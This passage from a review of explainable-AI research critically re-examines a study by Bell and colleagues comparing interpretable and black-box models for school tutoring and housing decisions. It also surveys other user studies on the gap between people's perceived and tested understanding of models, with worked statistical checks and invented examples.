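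For example, the education results for the important-feature task are consistent with 19 people being right only about their black-box model and 9 being right only about their interpretable one. In 28 tosses of a fair coin, the chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is 0.087. This p-value is above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the difference is not statistically significant.

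For the ratings, the researchers used a regression that allows for some people giving higher ratings than others in general. The p-values for all four measures were:

| Interpretable against black-box | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Output prediction | 0.296 | 0.296 |
| Most important feature | 0.087 | 0.108 |
| Felt they understood the model | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Found the model confusing | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

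Neither task showed a significant difference between the interpretable and black-box models. In both domains, however, people rated the interpretable models as significantly more confusing. The housing group also felt that they understood them less well.

In their discussion, Bell and colleagues write that the lack of a difference was "statistically robust with regards to four different explainability metrics". Their table contradicts this for the ratings, and in their results section they report a significant difference in confusion. They found no significant difference in tested understanding, but did find one in perceived understanding, in favour of the black boxes.

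Some of these results could be due to chance. With eight independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95^8, or about 34%. A strict correction divides 0.05 by eight, which lowers the threshold to 0.00625. The p-values for both confusion results still fall below it, but the one for the housing group's rating of its own understanding doesn't.

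### Output prediction changes direction between domains

The class averages combine displays that worked very differently. Bell and colleagues also compared each of the other three displays with the decision tree:

| Output prediction compared with the tree | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | worse (p = 0.099) | worse (p = 0.002) |
| Forest without SHAP | better (p = 0.102) | worse (p below 0.001) |
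| Forest with SHAP | worse (p = 0.185) | better (p = 0.092) |

The school staff predicted best with the forest alone, without the SHAP chart. The real-estate workers predicted best when the forest came with the chart, and they did significantly worse with the forest alone than with the tree. The formula was the only display with which both groups predicted worse than with the tree.

Adding a SHAP chart seems to have made the forest harder for the school staff to predict and easier for the real-estate workers. None of the education comparisons with the tree is significant, but the two forest displays also differ from each other. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, they are nearly three standard errors apart in education and more than five in housing, in opposite directions. A standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a result, so differences this large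 rarely arise by luck.

Bell and colleagues find the housing result natural because a SHAP chart is a local explanation and the task concerns one case. A chart for the house in question would nearly give away the answer, since its contributions add up to the model's output. This makes the education result more puzzling. The researchers suggest that local explanations help most when they differ from what the overall ranking already shows, and that the extra information can otherwise be a hindrance.

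Participants may also have needed different information for the two prediction problems. A teacher who knows that first-year grades matter most can make a sensible guess about a pupil with a very low grade. A real-estate worker who knows that the house's grade matters most still has to guess how good a house must be to sell for $645,000 in King County. Unlike a ranking, a tree diagram shows the values at which the model divides the cases. This would explain why the ranking alone was enough in only one domain, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

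The results don't support the paper's claim that black-box models, with and without SHAP, led to the best performance on both tasks in both domains. On this evidence, a housing agency choosing between a tree diagram and a forest with only a ranking would have good reason to choose the tree.

### Which input matters most

The appendix gives the number of people who chose each answer in the important-feature task. In education, the right answer was the first-year grade. The housing figures below are based on the assumption that the right answer was "house grade", a rating of the building, for every model.

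| People who named the most important feature | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 65 of 83 (78%) | 20 of 76 (26%) |
| Linear formula | 72 of 77 (94%) | 71 of 84 (85%) |
| Forest without SHAP | 60 of 69 (87%) | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Forest with SHAP | 87 of 91 (96%) | 75 of 88 (85%) |
| Both interpretable models | 137 of 160 (86%) | 91 of 160 (57%) |
| Both forest displays | 147 of 160 (92%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |

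In education, interpretable and black-box models are 6 percentage points apart, while the formula and the tree are 15 points apart. In housing, these gaps are 18 and 58 points. We can therefore predict little about how well people will do on this task from knowing that a model is interpretable, and much more from knowing whether they will see a formula or a tree.

The formula and the forest with SHAP have almost the same scores on this task in both domains. Rudin would have recommended the formula, and defenders of post-hoc explanation would have recommended the forest with SHAP. The black boxes' advantage comes entirely from the tree's low scores. In the housing group, 30 people with the tree chose the size of the living area, 24 chose the size of the house above ground, and fewer chose house grade. Bell and colleagues attribute this to people picking the input at the top of the tree or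 at the end of a branch.

The order of the four displays is the same in both domains, and the ranking of inputs may explain why. Everyone had it on the screen, and it already contained the answer. The SHAP charts repeated that answer by nearly always putting the same feature first, and the formula seems to have pointed the same way. The forest without SHAP added nothing, and the tree diagram drew people's attention to other inputs. On this reading, the task measured how well people could find an answer in the ranking and stick to it when the display drew their attention elsewhere. That skill is useful for a counsellor, but it's narrower than understanding the model.

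Even the people who had only the ranking often chose the wrong feature, including 27 of the 72 in the housing group who saw the forest without SHAP. The wording of the task may be part of the reason. Participants saw an individual pupil or house, but the question was about the model overall. A counsellor who saw Ben, the pupil with good grades and 30 absences, might well have answered "absences", which is right for Ben's score but not for the model as a whole. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that some participants read the question this way, and they think their results on this task are probably too pessimistic.

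### A mismatch in the housing figures

The education counts are consistent with the published test. The black boxes had ten more right answers than the interpretable models (147 against 137). A split of 19 to 9, where 9 is the test statistic in the paper's appendix, also gives a difference of ten.

The housing counts don't match the test results reported for them. The black boxes had 29 more right answers (120 against 91), but the appendix gives a test statistic of 14 and a p-value of 0.108, which fit a split of 25 to 14, a difference of only 11.

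The p-value depends on how the answers pair up within each person. The table of counts doesn't show this, but it is enough to work out the highest p-value that any pairing could produce. The p-value rises as more people are right about only one of their models, because a lead of 29 is less surprising in a larger group. Only 40 people were wrong about their black-box model, so at most 40 could have been right about only the interpretable model. If all 40 were, then 69 people were right about only the black box. That split gives a p-value of about 0.007, the highest possible.

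This check depends on "house grade" being the right answer. According to its caption, the education table marks the correct response in bold, but the housing table's caption doesn't identify one. House grade was by far the most common choice for three of the four displays. The relative sizes of the paper's housing statistics also fit a score of about 26% (20 out of 76) for the tree. If living area were the right answer for the tree, the tree's score would rise to 30 out of 76, the black boxes would lead by 19, and the highest possible p-value would be about 0.07, still below 0.108.

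The mismatch could have an ordinary cause, such as a test that used a different set of answers from the table. Bell and colleagues link to their anonymised data and analysis, so anyone with access could settle the matter by rerunning the test. If the counts are right, the housing group was significantly better at naming the most important feature of the black boxes. The finding of "no difference" would then not hold for that task either, though because of the tree and not because of interpretable models in general.

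A smaller oddity is that the output-prediction results have the same test statistic (13) and p-value (0.296) in both domains. Two separate groups of 160 people can produce the same split by chance, but the appendix has no table of output predictions to check this against.

### Who found the models confusing

Bell and colleagues counted people as confused if their average score on the three confusion items was 4 or more out of 5. By that standard, people were confused by the model they were shown about a third of the time (35.0% in education and 31.9% in housing).

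For education, the researchers also report how many people found each display confusing: 14 of the 69 who saw the forest without SHAP (20%), 22 of the 83 who saw the tree (27%), 35 of the 91 who saw the forest with SHAP (38%) and 41 of the 77 who saw the formula (53%). Here too the class averages are misleading. The school staff found the interpretable models more confusing on average because the formula confused more than half of those who saw it, but a smaller share found the tree confusing than the forest with SHAP.

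The housing group rated the formula and the forest without SHAP about as confusing as the tree, but rated the forest with SHAP significantly less confusing than the tree (p < 0.001). In each domain, the display people found least confusing was also the one that led to the best output predictions. This was the forest without SHAP in education and the forest with SHAP in housing.

The formula is the exception to this agreement between ratings and scores. The education group rated it the most confusing display, yet 94% of those who read it correctly named the most important feature. Participants who found the formula confusing may have been thinking of the arithmetic, which the important-feature task doesn't require.

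In education, people who reported confusion were also worse at predicting outputs, except with the forest that had no chart. The researchers see this as a sign of information overload. The exception is based on only 14 people, and confusion might just as easily result from finding the task hard as cause people to fail it.

### Why "no significant difference" is not "no difference"

A test can fail to find a difference because there isn't one or because the study is too small to detect it. An approximate margin of error shows what this study could detect. If about 75% of people answer correctly and 160 separate people see each class, the 95% margin on the difference is:

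1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25 / 160) ≈ 0.095

The margin is therefore roughly 10 percentage points either way. Even if the study found no gap, the true gap could be 9 points in favour of the formula and the tree. A difference of that size would matter to a district with hundreds of pupils to review.

To show that two displays work about equally well, researchers need a different kind of test. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for checking whether altered images look as realistic to people as real ones, uses an equivalence test. In such a test, researchers first decide which differences are small enough to ignore, say those under 10 points. They then test whether black boxes are less than 10 points better and, separately, whether black boxes are less than 10 points worse. They can claim equivalence only if both tests succeed.

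This takes more people. If the true difference is zero, 75% of answers are correct, and the researchers want an 80% chance of success, each group needs:

2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.10² ≈ 320 people

That is twice as many as Bell and colleagues had for each class. But the calculation assumes that different people see each class. In their design, the same person answered for both models, which is more efficient because differences in ability between people partly cancel out.

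For output prediction, the test statistic of 13 and p-value of 0.296 fit a split of 20 to 13, which is a lead of 7 people out of 160, or about 4 percentage points. The lead presumably favours the black boxes, since the researchers write that participants did better with them. The equivalence test described above succeeds if a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within 10 points of zero. Here the interval runs from 1.5 points in favour of the interpretable models to just over 10 points in favour of the black boxes, so the study narrowly fails to show equivalence.

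The experiment makes it unlikely that people predict the interpretable models much better than the black boxes, at least on average, for these models and these few profiles. It compared the tree and the formula together with a forest that came with a ranking and, for about half its readers, a SHAP chart. It can't rule out that people predict these black boxes somewhat better.

### What the researchers conclude, and what others have made of it

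Bell and colleagues state their main claim with varying strength. They report that they found no significant difference, but they also write that black boxes "may be as explainable" as interpretable models, and elsewhere that black boxes may often be the *most* explainable. The data best support the most cautious version. The researchers say that they are not arguing for the use of black boxes in all contexts, and that developers remain responsible for transparency and fairness. They ask readers to treat the study as "one data point".

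Bell and colleagues list several limits of their study. The participants had nothing at stake, since no teacher in the survey knew a pupil whose tutoring depended on the answer. Other researchers had already questioned whether small tasks like these reflect how people make real decisions with a model. The study covers two policy areas, and Bell and colleagues want it repeated in more. They also didn't interview anyone, so they can't say what confused some participants.

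*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) overstates the result when it says the study demonstrated "no inherent superiority of interpretable models in terms of explainability". One tree and one formula in each domain can't demonstrate that about a whole class of models, especially when the two differ so much from each other. *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023), which also cites the experiment, makes a more modest claim in its subtitle, that transparency is "necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility". The low scores for the housing tree are consistent with transparency being insufficient, but the high scores for the forest with SHAP are harder to reconcile with it being necessary.

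*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) gives a reason to avoid this kind of comparison. Its experiments use only decision trees and logistic regression, because a post-hoc explanation may misdescribe the black box, and a reader's mistake could then be due to either the reader or the explanation. This is a good reason for psychologists who want to isolate how people misread models, but it matters less to an agency choosing a display. In the output-prediction task, the right answer is whatever the forest actually does, so a misleading chart would rightly lower the display's score.

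The reversal between domains is not unusual in this field. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that in earlier studies, the effect of explanations on tested understanding varied with the type of explanation and the dataset. Some explanations helped, some had no effect, and some were associated with worse performance. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many such inconsistencies come from differences in participants' knowledge, and recommends repeating studies with other groups.

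Bell and colleagues recruited people who work in the relevant fields, avoiding a common weakness of such studies, most of which rely on non-experts. But the school staff saw only pupil cases and the real-estate workers saw only housing cases, so nobody can tell from the results whether the SHAP chart helped in housing because of the people, the data or the particular forest. Showing housing cases to some school staff and pupil cases to some real-estate workers would help separate these explanations.

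No published study seems to have repeated the experiment directly. Tests with people are rare in this field. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports that a search of 18,254 papers on explainable AI found only 128, or 0.7%, that included any evaluation by people.

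## Other comparisons, and the gap between perceived and tested understanding

School staff in the experiment by Bell and colleagues found the formula confusing but did well when tested on its most important input. Many other comparisons of readable and black-box models measured only people's impressions or only their test performance. These comparisons also come mainly from health, consumer credit and university admissions, so they are indirect evidence about tutoring lists or tax inspections.

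### What people say they find easy

In a 2022 study about health rather than public policy, Herm and colleagues tested whether medical students' opinions matched the order of the models on the accuracy curve. One hundred students rated models that detect heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and another 101 rated models that look for tumours in brain scans. Each student saw how five models had reached particular predictions and rated each explanation from 1 (very low) to 7 (very high). The researchers withheld the models' accuracy so that it could not influence the ratings.

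| Median rating out of 7 | Heart disease | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 6 | 4 |
| Random forest | 5 | 4 |
| Linear regression | 4 | 3 |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 3 |
| Neural network | 2 | 2 |

The students rated the random forest above linear regression for both datasets, although the usual curve has linear regression as the most explainable of these models and the forest as one of the least. Their ratings fell into three groups instead of declining steadily, with the two tree-based models at the top, the two models that use weights in the middle and the neural network at the bottom. For heart disease, they rated the tree and the forest about equally, and did the same for linear regression and the support vector machine. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) used four datasets, with both low and high stakes, and also found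 a much less gradual decline than the curve shows.

The forest contained 100 trees, but the researchers did not show all of them, so its high rating doesn't mean that people find 100 trees as easy to read as one. The researchers think the forest was rated higher because a single tree is easy to follow, and that their study overestimated how explainable such models are.

Some of the results support Rudin. The single tree had the highest median rating for heart disease, and the neural network, which came without any explanation, had the lowest for both datasets. Linear regression's middling rating fits her view less well. The researchers suspect that some students did not know how to read its weights, but a school counsellor might not know how to read them either.

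In a second experiment, 98 people rated the neural network for brain scans again, this time with five types of post-hoc explanation. Without an explanation, its median rating was again 2. A global explanation of which areas the network generally relies on raised the median only to 3. Local explanations raised it much more. Highlighting the areas that mattered for the scan in question brought the median to 6, as did showing similar scans with their predictions.

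This is encouraging for people who want to explain black boxes, since the plain decision tree had only reached 4 on brain scans (with different raters). But Herm and colleagues wanted to learn which explanations people prefer, regardless of whether they describe the model correctly. A highly rated explanation could therefore still be plausible but false, as Lipton worries. The researchers acknowledge that they measured perception, not understanding.

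The length of a model also affects how easy people find it. *Partially Interpretable Estimators (PIE)* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) presents a model that adds up a contribution from each feature and then adds a correction from a black box. In the paper's example, the model predicts that someone earns $150,000: $40,000 for a doctorate, $80,000 for a computer science degree, $20,000 for working in California, and $10,000 from the black box, which accounts for how the features combine.

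The researchers asked 57 students of computer science, statistics and business analytics to rate from 1 to 5 how easy such models were to understand. Everyone rated a linear model with seven features and a partly interpretable model with six features, in which the black box supplied 10% of the prediction. Each student also rated either a linear model with 14 features or a partly interpretable one in which the black box supplied 40%.

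The students found the model with the 10% black-box part almost as easy as the seven-feature formula, and easier than the 14-feature formula, which had no hidden part. When the black box supplied 40%, ratings fell, and some students called the model vague. The differences were small, and only about half of the students saw each of the last two models, but the result suggests that people may prefer a short explanation with a small gap to a complete one that is twice as long. Rudin also wants models to be short, but she would object to the gap.

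### Feeling able to change the outcome

Experiments that measure both perceived and tested understanding can show whether such preferences are a good guide to what people understand. John-Mathews (2021), in *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI*, asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500 over 26 months. The algorithm used six facts about the applicant. This consumer-credit study put participants in the position of the person affected, not of an official.

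Each group of 100 people received a different account of the refusal. One group received no explanation. Another saw a points score, in which each fact earned points and the loan was approved if the total passed a threshold. The other two groups learned that a small neural network had refused the loan. One of them saw a Shapley explanation, the kind that SHAP produces, which showed how important each fact was to the decision. The other saw a counterfactual explanation, which gave the loan amount and duration that would have turned the refusal into an approval.

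Comparing explanations of two models can be unfair if one model is better or works differently. John-Mathews chose an applicant for whom both models gave the same post-hoc explanation, and the models predicted about equally well.

People first rated their own understanding from 1 to 7, then answered six questions that each had a correct answer. Two asked whether a fact had counted for or against the applicant, two asked how to change the application to improve its chances, and two asked how the algorithm would respond to a different applicant.

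| Average | No explanation | Points score | Shapley | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they understood the algorithm (1–7) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| For or against: right answers out of 2 | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| Felt able to change the outcome (1–7) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
| How to change it: right answers out of 2 | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| Felt able to predict other cases (1–7) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
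| Other cases: right answers out of 2 | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

People felt they understood the points score better than the Shapley explanation, but those given the Shapley explanation did better on the for-or-against questions. This reversal may be due to chance. John-Mathews compared each explanation with no explanation, but did not compare the two with each other. If a person's two answers are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the gap of 0.16 is a little under two standard errors. The questions also suited the Shapley explanation, which is designed to show how much each fact contributed.

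Perceived and tested understanding differed more on how to change the outcome. People with the Shapley explanation felt significantly more able to change it than people with no explanation, but they answered barely more questions correctly (0.55 against 0.49). The explanation showed that the loan amount mattered but not what a different amount would do, and people seem to have mistaken the first kind of information for the second.

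The algorithm was more likely to approve the applicant for €3,500 than for €1,500, although most people would expect a bank to prefer a smaller loan. That may be why the group with no explanation got only about a quarter of these answers right. The group with the points score got more than two-thirds right, better even than the group with the counterfactual explanation, who had seen the amount and duration that would reverse the decision.

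People who saw the counterfactual explanation were significantly worse at predicting other cases than people who saw no explanation, even though they felt more able to do so. John-Mathews suggests that the explanation drew their attention to the loan amount and duration and away from everything else.

John-Mathews concludes that practitioners should prefer simple models wherever possible. The evidence is preliminary and comes from a short paper with one fictional applicant and two questions per skill. But the readable points score had its largest lead over the Shapley explanation on questions about what would happen if an input changed. Bell and colleagues did not test this skill, which a counsellor would need to work out whether a grade of 12 would take Ana off the tutoring list.

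### Running the model by hand

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, a 2019 non-policy study, found readable models easier to understand than neural networks overall. Its 1,000 participants worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression or a small neural network, then said what the output would be if one input were slightly different.

The researchers trained the models on invented data and called the inputs *a*, *b* and so on, so nobody could rely on knowledge of schools or houses. They also balanced the cases so that someone who always gave the same answer would be right half the time. Common-sense guesses therefore could not raise the scores, although they might have in the experiment by Bell and colleagues.

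The researchers also counted the steps a computer needs for each prediction. People took longer and made more mistakes on predictions that needed more steps. The number of steps can vary within a single model. In one of their trees, an input that reached an answer after five levels took 17 steps, and one that reached an answer after ten levels took 32. A counsellor might therefore understand the model's decision about one pupil easily and struggle with its decision about the next.

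The experiment gives Rudin fairly direct support, but it compared readable models with a neural network that people had to calculate by hand. An agency that chose a black box would instead give its staff an explanation or a tool to help, and the experiment tested neither.

### Showing the workings or letting people experiment

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (2019), Cheng, Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of help. Their experiment was about admission to a master's programme at a public university, which is closer to a public-policy decision than a bank loan is. The 199 participants were online workers in the United States, not admissions staff.

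Every display used the same linear model, which took in 15 facts about each applicant, so the experiment compared ways of showing a model, not types of model. Some people saw a bar chart of how the weighted facts added up to the decision, and others saw only the facts and the decision. In each group, some people could change an applicant's details and see the effect on the decision, while the rest saw only fixed examples. A control group saw only a list of the facts the algorithm considered.

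All participants then answered 12 questions with right answers and rated the statement "I understand the admission algorithm" from 1 to 7. Most people would guess that higher grades help an applicant even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm, so the researchers hid the names of some attributes and asked what raising "Unnamed Attribute 1" would do.

The published coefficients give these averages:

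| Display | Right answers out of 12 | Self-rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Fixed examples, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Fixed examples, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Adjustable, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| Adjustable, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Cheng and colleagues report that showing the workings led to about one more right answer but had no significant effect on people's ratings of their own understanding. The gain looks somewhat smaller, since the averages differ by 0.8 for the fixed examples and 0.6 for the adjustable displays. The published figure of 1.09 seems to come from a regression that counted the control group among the people who saw fixed examples with the workings hidden. The average advantage of about 0.7 is still a little more than two standard errors, so it supports the basic finding, though less strongly.

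People who saw the algorithm's workings rated their own understanding almost the same as people who didn't. Cheng and colleagues suggest two reasons. The bar chart shows how complicated the algorithm is, so people may underestimate how well they understand it. The chart also takes effort to read, which may make them less confident.

The choice between fixed and adjustable displays made a bigger difference. People who could experiment with a hidden formula scored higher than people who could see the formula's workings but not experiment, and they felt they understood it somewhat better. But people took five to seven minutes longer with the adjustable displays than with the list of facts.

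For the district, this weakens one argument for the readable model. People given the Shapley explanation in the French experiment couldn't say what a change would do, but a computer can rerun a forest with a different grade as easily as it can rerun a formula. A counsellor with an adjustable display could try a grade of 12 for Ana. The counsellor might still struggle to form a general idea of how the forest behaves, since the same change can have different effects for different pupils. Cheng and colleagues used only a linear model, so their experiment doesn't show how well people learn about a forest by changing its inputs.

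Perceived and tested understanding were also related to different parts of people's backgrounds. People with a bachelor's degree got about one more answer right but did not rate their understanding more highly. Ratings were higher among people who described themselves as more familiar with technology, although they did not get more answers right. An agency that asked for volunteers who understood the algorithm could easily get people who felt familiar with technology but understood the algorithm no better than others.

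### Explanations written by AI

Agencies can now ask a language model to explain a chart in plain words. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested this in a non-policy experiment with 128 people recruited in August 2026. Participants saw charts that explained models in seven settings, including credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. They saw each chart twice, once alone and once beside a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two of the seven charts came from SHAP, and the others included two heat maps and a ranking of inputs by importance.

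After each chart, people rated the statement "I understand how the model works" from 1 to 5. The text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust in the model's prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Perceived understanding rose in all seven settings, and it rose most among people who rarely used tools for explaining AI. The gain was slightly larger in an earlier run with 63 people and an older language model.

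Participants did not have to answer any questions about what the models did. Truss and colleagues say the text may have helped people understand the charts, or a logical-sounding explanation may have created an illusion of understanding. They recommend that organisations also test people's comprehension and ability to spot errors, especially when the stakes are high.

The content of the texts is another reason for caution, because the researchers had asked the language model to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. In the text about circuit boards, people read that heat maps like the one in front of them had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. Perceived understanding rose most in the circuit-board setting.

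Higher trust also doesn't show that people understand a model. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a study of displays for biased models, found an inverse relationship between comprehension and trust. Someone who understands an unfair model should trust it less.

The studies compare as follows:

| Study | Setting | What it compared | Perceived understanding | Tested understanding |
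|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herm and colleagues, 2022 | Health | Five types of model | Tree and forest highest, neural network lowest | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | Student survey | Linear models and partly black-box models | Small black-box part easier than 14 features | Not measured |
| John-Mathews, 2021 | Consumer credit | Points score and explained neural network | Points score higher | Shapley higher on for-or-against questions, points score higher on changes and other cases |
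| *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, 2019 | Invented data | Tree, logistic regression and neural network | Not reported | Tree and logistic regression higher overall |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | University admissions | One linear model with workings shown or hidden | No significant difference | Higher with workings shown |
| Truss and colleagues, 2026 | Seven non-policy settings | Charts with and without AI-written text | Higher with text | Not measured |

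The three studies that tested people all found some advantage for readable models or visible workings. These results favour Rudin more than those of Bell and colleagues do, but *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports that researchers disagree about whether people do better on tests of understanding with readable or black-box models.

### Why ratings and scores come apart

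The same survey describes one cause of inflated ratings, the illusion of explanatory depth. People tend to think they understand a complex system until they have to use that understanding. People consistently rated their own understanding of a model lower after researchers asked them to apply what they had learned about it.

The order of the questions may affect the ratings. John-Mathews asked for ratings before the test, and people rated the readable model highest. Bell and colleagues asked for ratings after the tasks, and people found the readable models more confusing. People may not realize how hard a formula is to use until they have tried it. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments differ in many other ways, but researchers could easily test it by asking half of the participants for ratings before the tasks and half after.

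Ratings can also be too low, or stay the same while understanding improves. In *Better Together?* (2024), a study of novices discussing AI systems, most participants rated their understanding the same before and after they received explanations, yet said in conversation that they now understood more. They explained that their standard had changed, because they had first judged their understanding against a short introduction and now knew how much more there was to learn.

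A counsellor might likewise rate her understanding 4 out of 5 after hearing that the district's model "uses grades and attendance", and 4 again after an afternoon studying the formula. The two ratings would mean different things, and the district would wrongly conclude that she had learned nothing that afternoon.

People also differ in what they mean by understanding. *Information That Matters* (2024) describes interviews with 24 people about algorithms that make decisions affecting the public. Before receiving any explanation, only four said they did not understand the system well. The others gave similar ratings, but their reasons varied noticeably in detail.

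People can overrate or underrate their own understanding, so a high rating alone doesn't prove that someone is mistaken. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of educational videos, notes that an illusion exists only when people's actual understanding differs from what they believe it to be. Finding one requires both a self-rating and a test of understanding.

Besides using multiple-choice questions, researchers can test understanding by asking people to explain an algorithm in their own words. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2023) used this task to study a real public-sector algorithm, which Austria's employment agency planned to use to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work. The agency piloted it but never put it into regular use. The researchers explained the algorithm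 to 30 people, including users and people whom such a system would affect, through written text, conversation or an interactive display, then gave each person this task and others.

This approach can reveal misunderstandings that nobody thought to ask about. Schmude and colleagues looked for six signs of understanding, including whether people could apply what they had learned and see the matter from someone else's position. They also list "not knowing that we do not understand" among the barriers to understanding, and people can't report a misunderstanding on a rating scale if they are unaware of it. But the researchers explained only one algorithm to participants, so the study can't show whether people would have understood a different type of model better.

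The district should therefore give counsellors a few pupils' records and ask what the model would output if a grade or an absence changed. In some of the cases, the correct answer should go against common sense. Ratings are still worth collecting, because a counsellor who finds a display confusing may stop using it even if she can pass the test.

People who find an explanation easy may be right that they understand what it says. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, people understood the stated content of the explanations they found easiest, but they did badly on questions about what those explanations had left out.

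## Why people misread models they can see

A counsellor who has the whole tree or formula on her screen can still misread it. Researchers have several explanations, which call for different remedies. If the display draws attention to the wrong input, a designer can change the display. If an input means nothing to the reader, the developers may have to take it out of the model.

### The top of the tree

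Some participants in the experiment by Bell and colleagues seem to have picked the input at the top of the tree as the most important. Xuan, Small and colleagues report the same tendency in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. The top input isn't always the most important, but it is a natural guess because every case has to pass through the first question.

Suppose that 50 of 100 pupils failed. Feature A is whether a pupil lives in town or in the countryside, and feature B is whether the pupil takes the school bus. (The figures are invented.)

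| | Takes the bus | Doesn't take the bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 15 of 15 failed | 0 of 35 failed | 15 of 50 failed |
| Countryside | 0 of 15 failed | 35 of 35 failed | 35 of 50 failed |
| Total | 15 of 30 failed | 35 of 70 failed | 50 of 100 failed |

Tree-building methods often measure how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity. If a share p of the group failed, the impurity is 2 × p × (1 − p). For all 100 pupils it is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Splitting them by home gives two groups with an impurity of 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 each, so impurity falls by 0.08. The bus question then separates passes from failures perfectly within each group, although the same answer goes with failing in one group and passing in the other. Impurity falls by the remaining 0.42.

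A common measure of a feature's importance in a tree, which Xuan and colleagues used, is the fall in impurity at that feature's splits. By this measure, home accounts for 0.08 out of 0.50, or 16% of the importance, and the bus accounts for 84%, although home is at the top of the tree.

The tree starts with home because the usual methods add one question at a time, each time using the one that reduces impurity most. Half of the bus riders failed, and so did half of the others, so starting with the bus would leave impurity unchanged at 0.50.

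However, people who name the top input, home, may understand the predictions and simply have a different measure of importance in mind. If the tree asked about the bus first and home second, each pupil's prediction would stay the same, but home would get all the credit. Shuffling would put home only slightly ahead, because about 50% of the tree's predictions would become wrong if the district shuffled the pupils' homes, against 42% if it shuffled the bus column.

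This defence is weaker for the participants in the experiment by Bell and colleagues, whose instructions explained what the ranking of inputs meant.

### One formula, one pupil

People who saw the model's linear formula predicted its output poorly. Bell and colleagues say this was because the formula describes the whole model, while the task was to predict the output for a single pupil or house.

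Imagine that the district's formula has eight terms and starts from 0.62. Dina, another invented pupil, has a first-year grade of 11:

| Input | Weight | Dina's value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grade | −0.04 | 11 | −0.44 |
| Failed courses | +0.09 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Absences | +0.01 | 14 | +0.14 |
| Mother's education (0–4) | −0.02 | 2 | −0.04 |
| Family relationships (1–5) | −0.01 | 4 | −0.04 |
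| Evenings out per week | +0.02 | 4 | +0.08 |
| Study time (1–4) | −0.02 | 2 | −0.04 |
| Travel time (1–4) | +0.03 | 1 | +0.03 |

Dina's score is 0.31, so she gets a tutoring place if the cut-off is 0.30. To work this out by hand, the counsellor has to do eight multiplications, eight additions or subtractions, and a comparison. If the counsellor has a 98% chance of getting each of these 17 steps right, and the errors are independent, the chance of getting them all right is 0.98^17, or about 71%. Even a small slip can change the decision, since leaving out travel time would give a score of 0.28 and Dina would not get a place.

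Other questions are much easier. The signs in the formula show which inputs raise the score, and ten more absences add 0.10 for any pupil. This fits the French loan experiment, in which people with the readable points score did best on questions about how to change the outcome. A formula can therefore be a good guide to a single case when the question is about a change, though working out the total takes more effort.

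Scope can't be the whole explanation, because a ranking of inputs also describes the whole model, and the school staff who had only the ranking predicted best. Staff who saw the formula may have tried to do the arithmetic and either made mistakes or given up.

Defenders of readable models reply that nobody needs to do this arithmetic by hand, because a computer can fill in the last column of the table for each pupil. For a linear formula, those figures are the model's actual calculation, so the counsellor loses nothing by letting the computer do it.

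### Too much information

Bell and colleagues also suggest that interpretable models can overload people. People can take in only so much at once, so beyond some point each added detail makes the relevant one harder to find. If so, black-box models have an advantage because there is less of them to show.

Their evidence is that confused school staff predicted outputs worse with every display except the forest alone, which gave the least information. People with an average confusion rating of 2.5 or less, whom they counted as unconfused, seemed to benefit from more information. The comparison leaves out the 108 of 320 ratings that fell between this threshold and the one for confusion.

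This comparison can't prove that the information caused the confusion, because the researchers didn't assign people to be confused. Suppose 60 of 100 school staff are good at reading charts and get 90% of predictions right, while the other 40 are poor at it and get 60% right. If only the poor readers call the display confusing, the confused group will score 30 percentage points lower, even if the display didn't affect anyone's performance.

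People also gave these ratings after the tasks, so struggling with the questions could have caused their confusion. The few people confused by the simplest display may differ in other ways from the many confused by the formula.

A better test would randomly assign people to see more or less information about the same model. The experiment did this only with the forest's SHAP chart. The chart seems to have helped in one domain and hurt in the other, so extra information doesn't always do harm.

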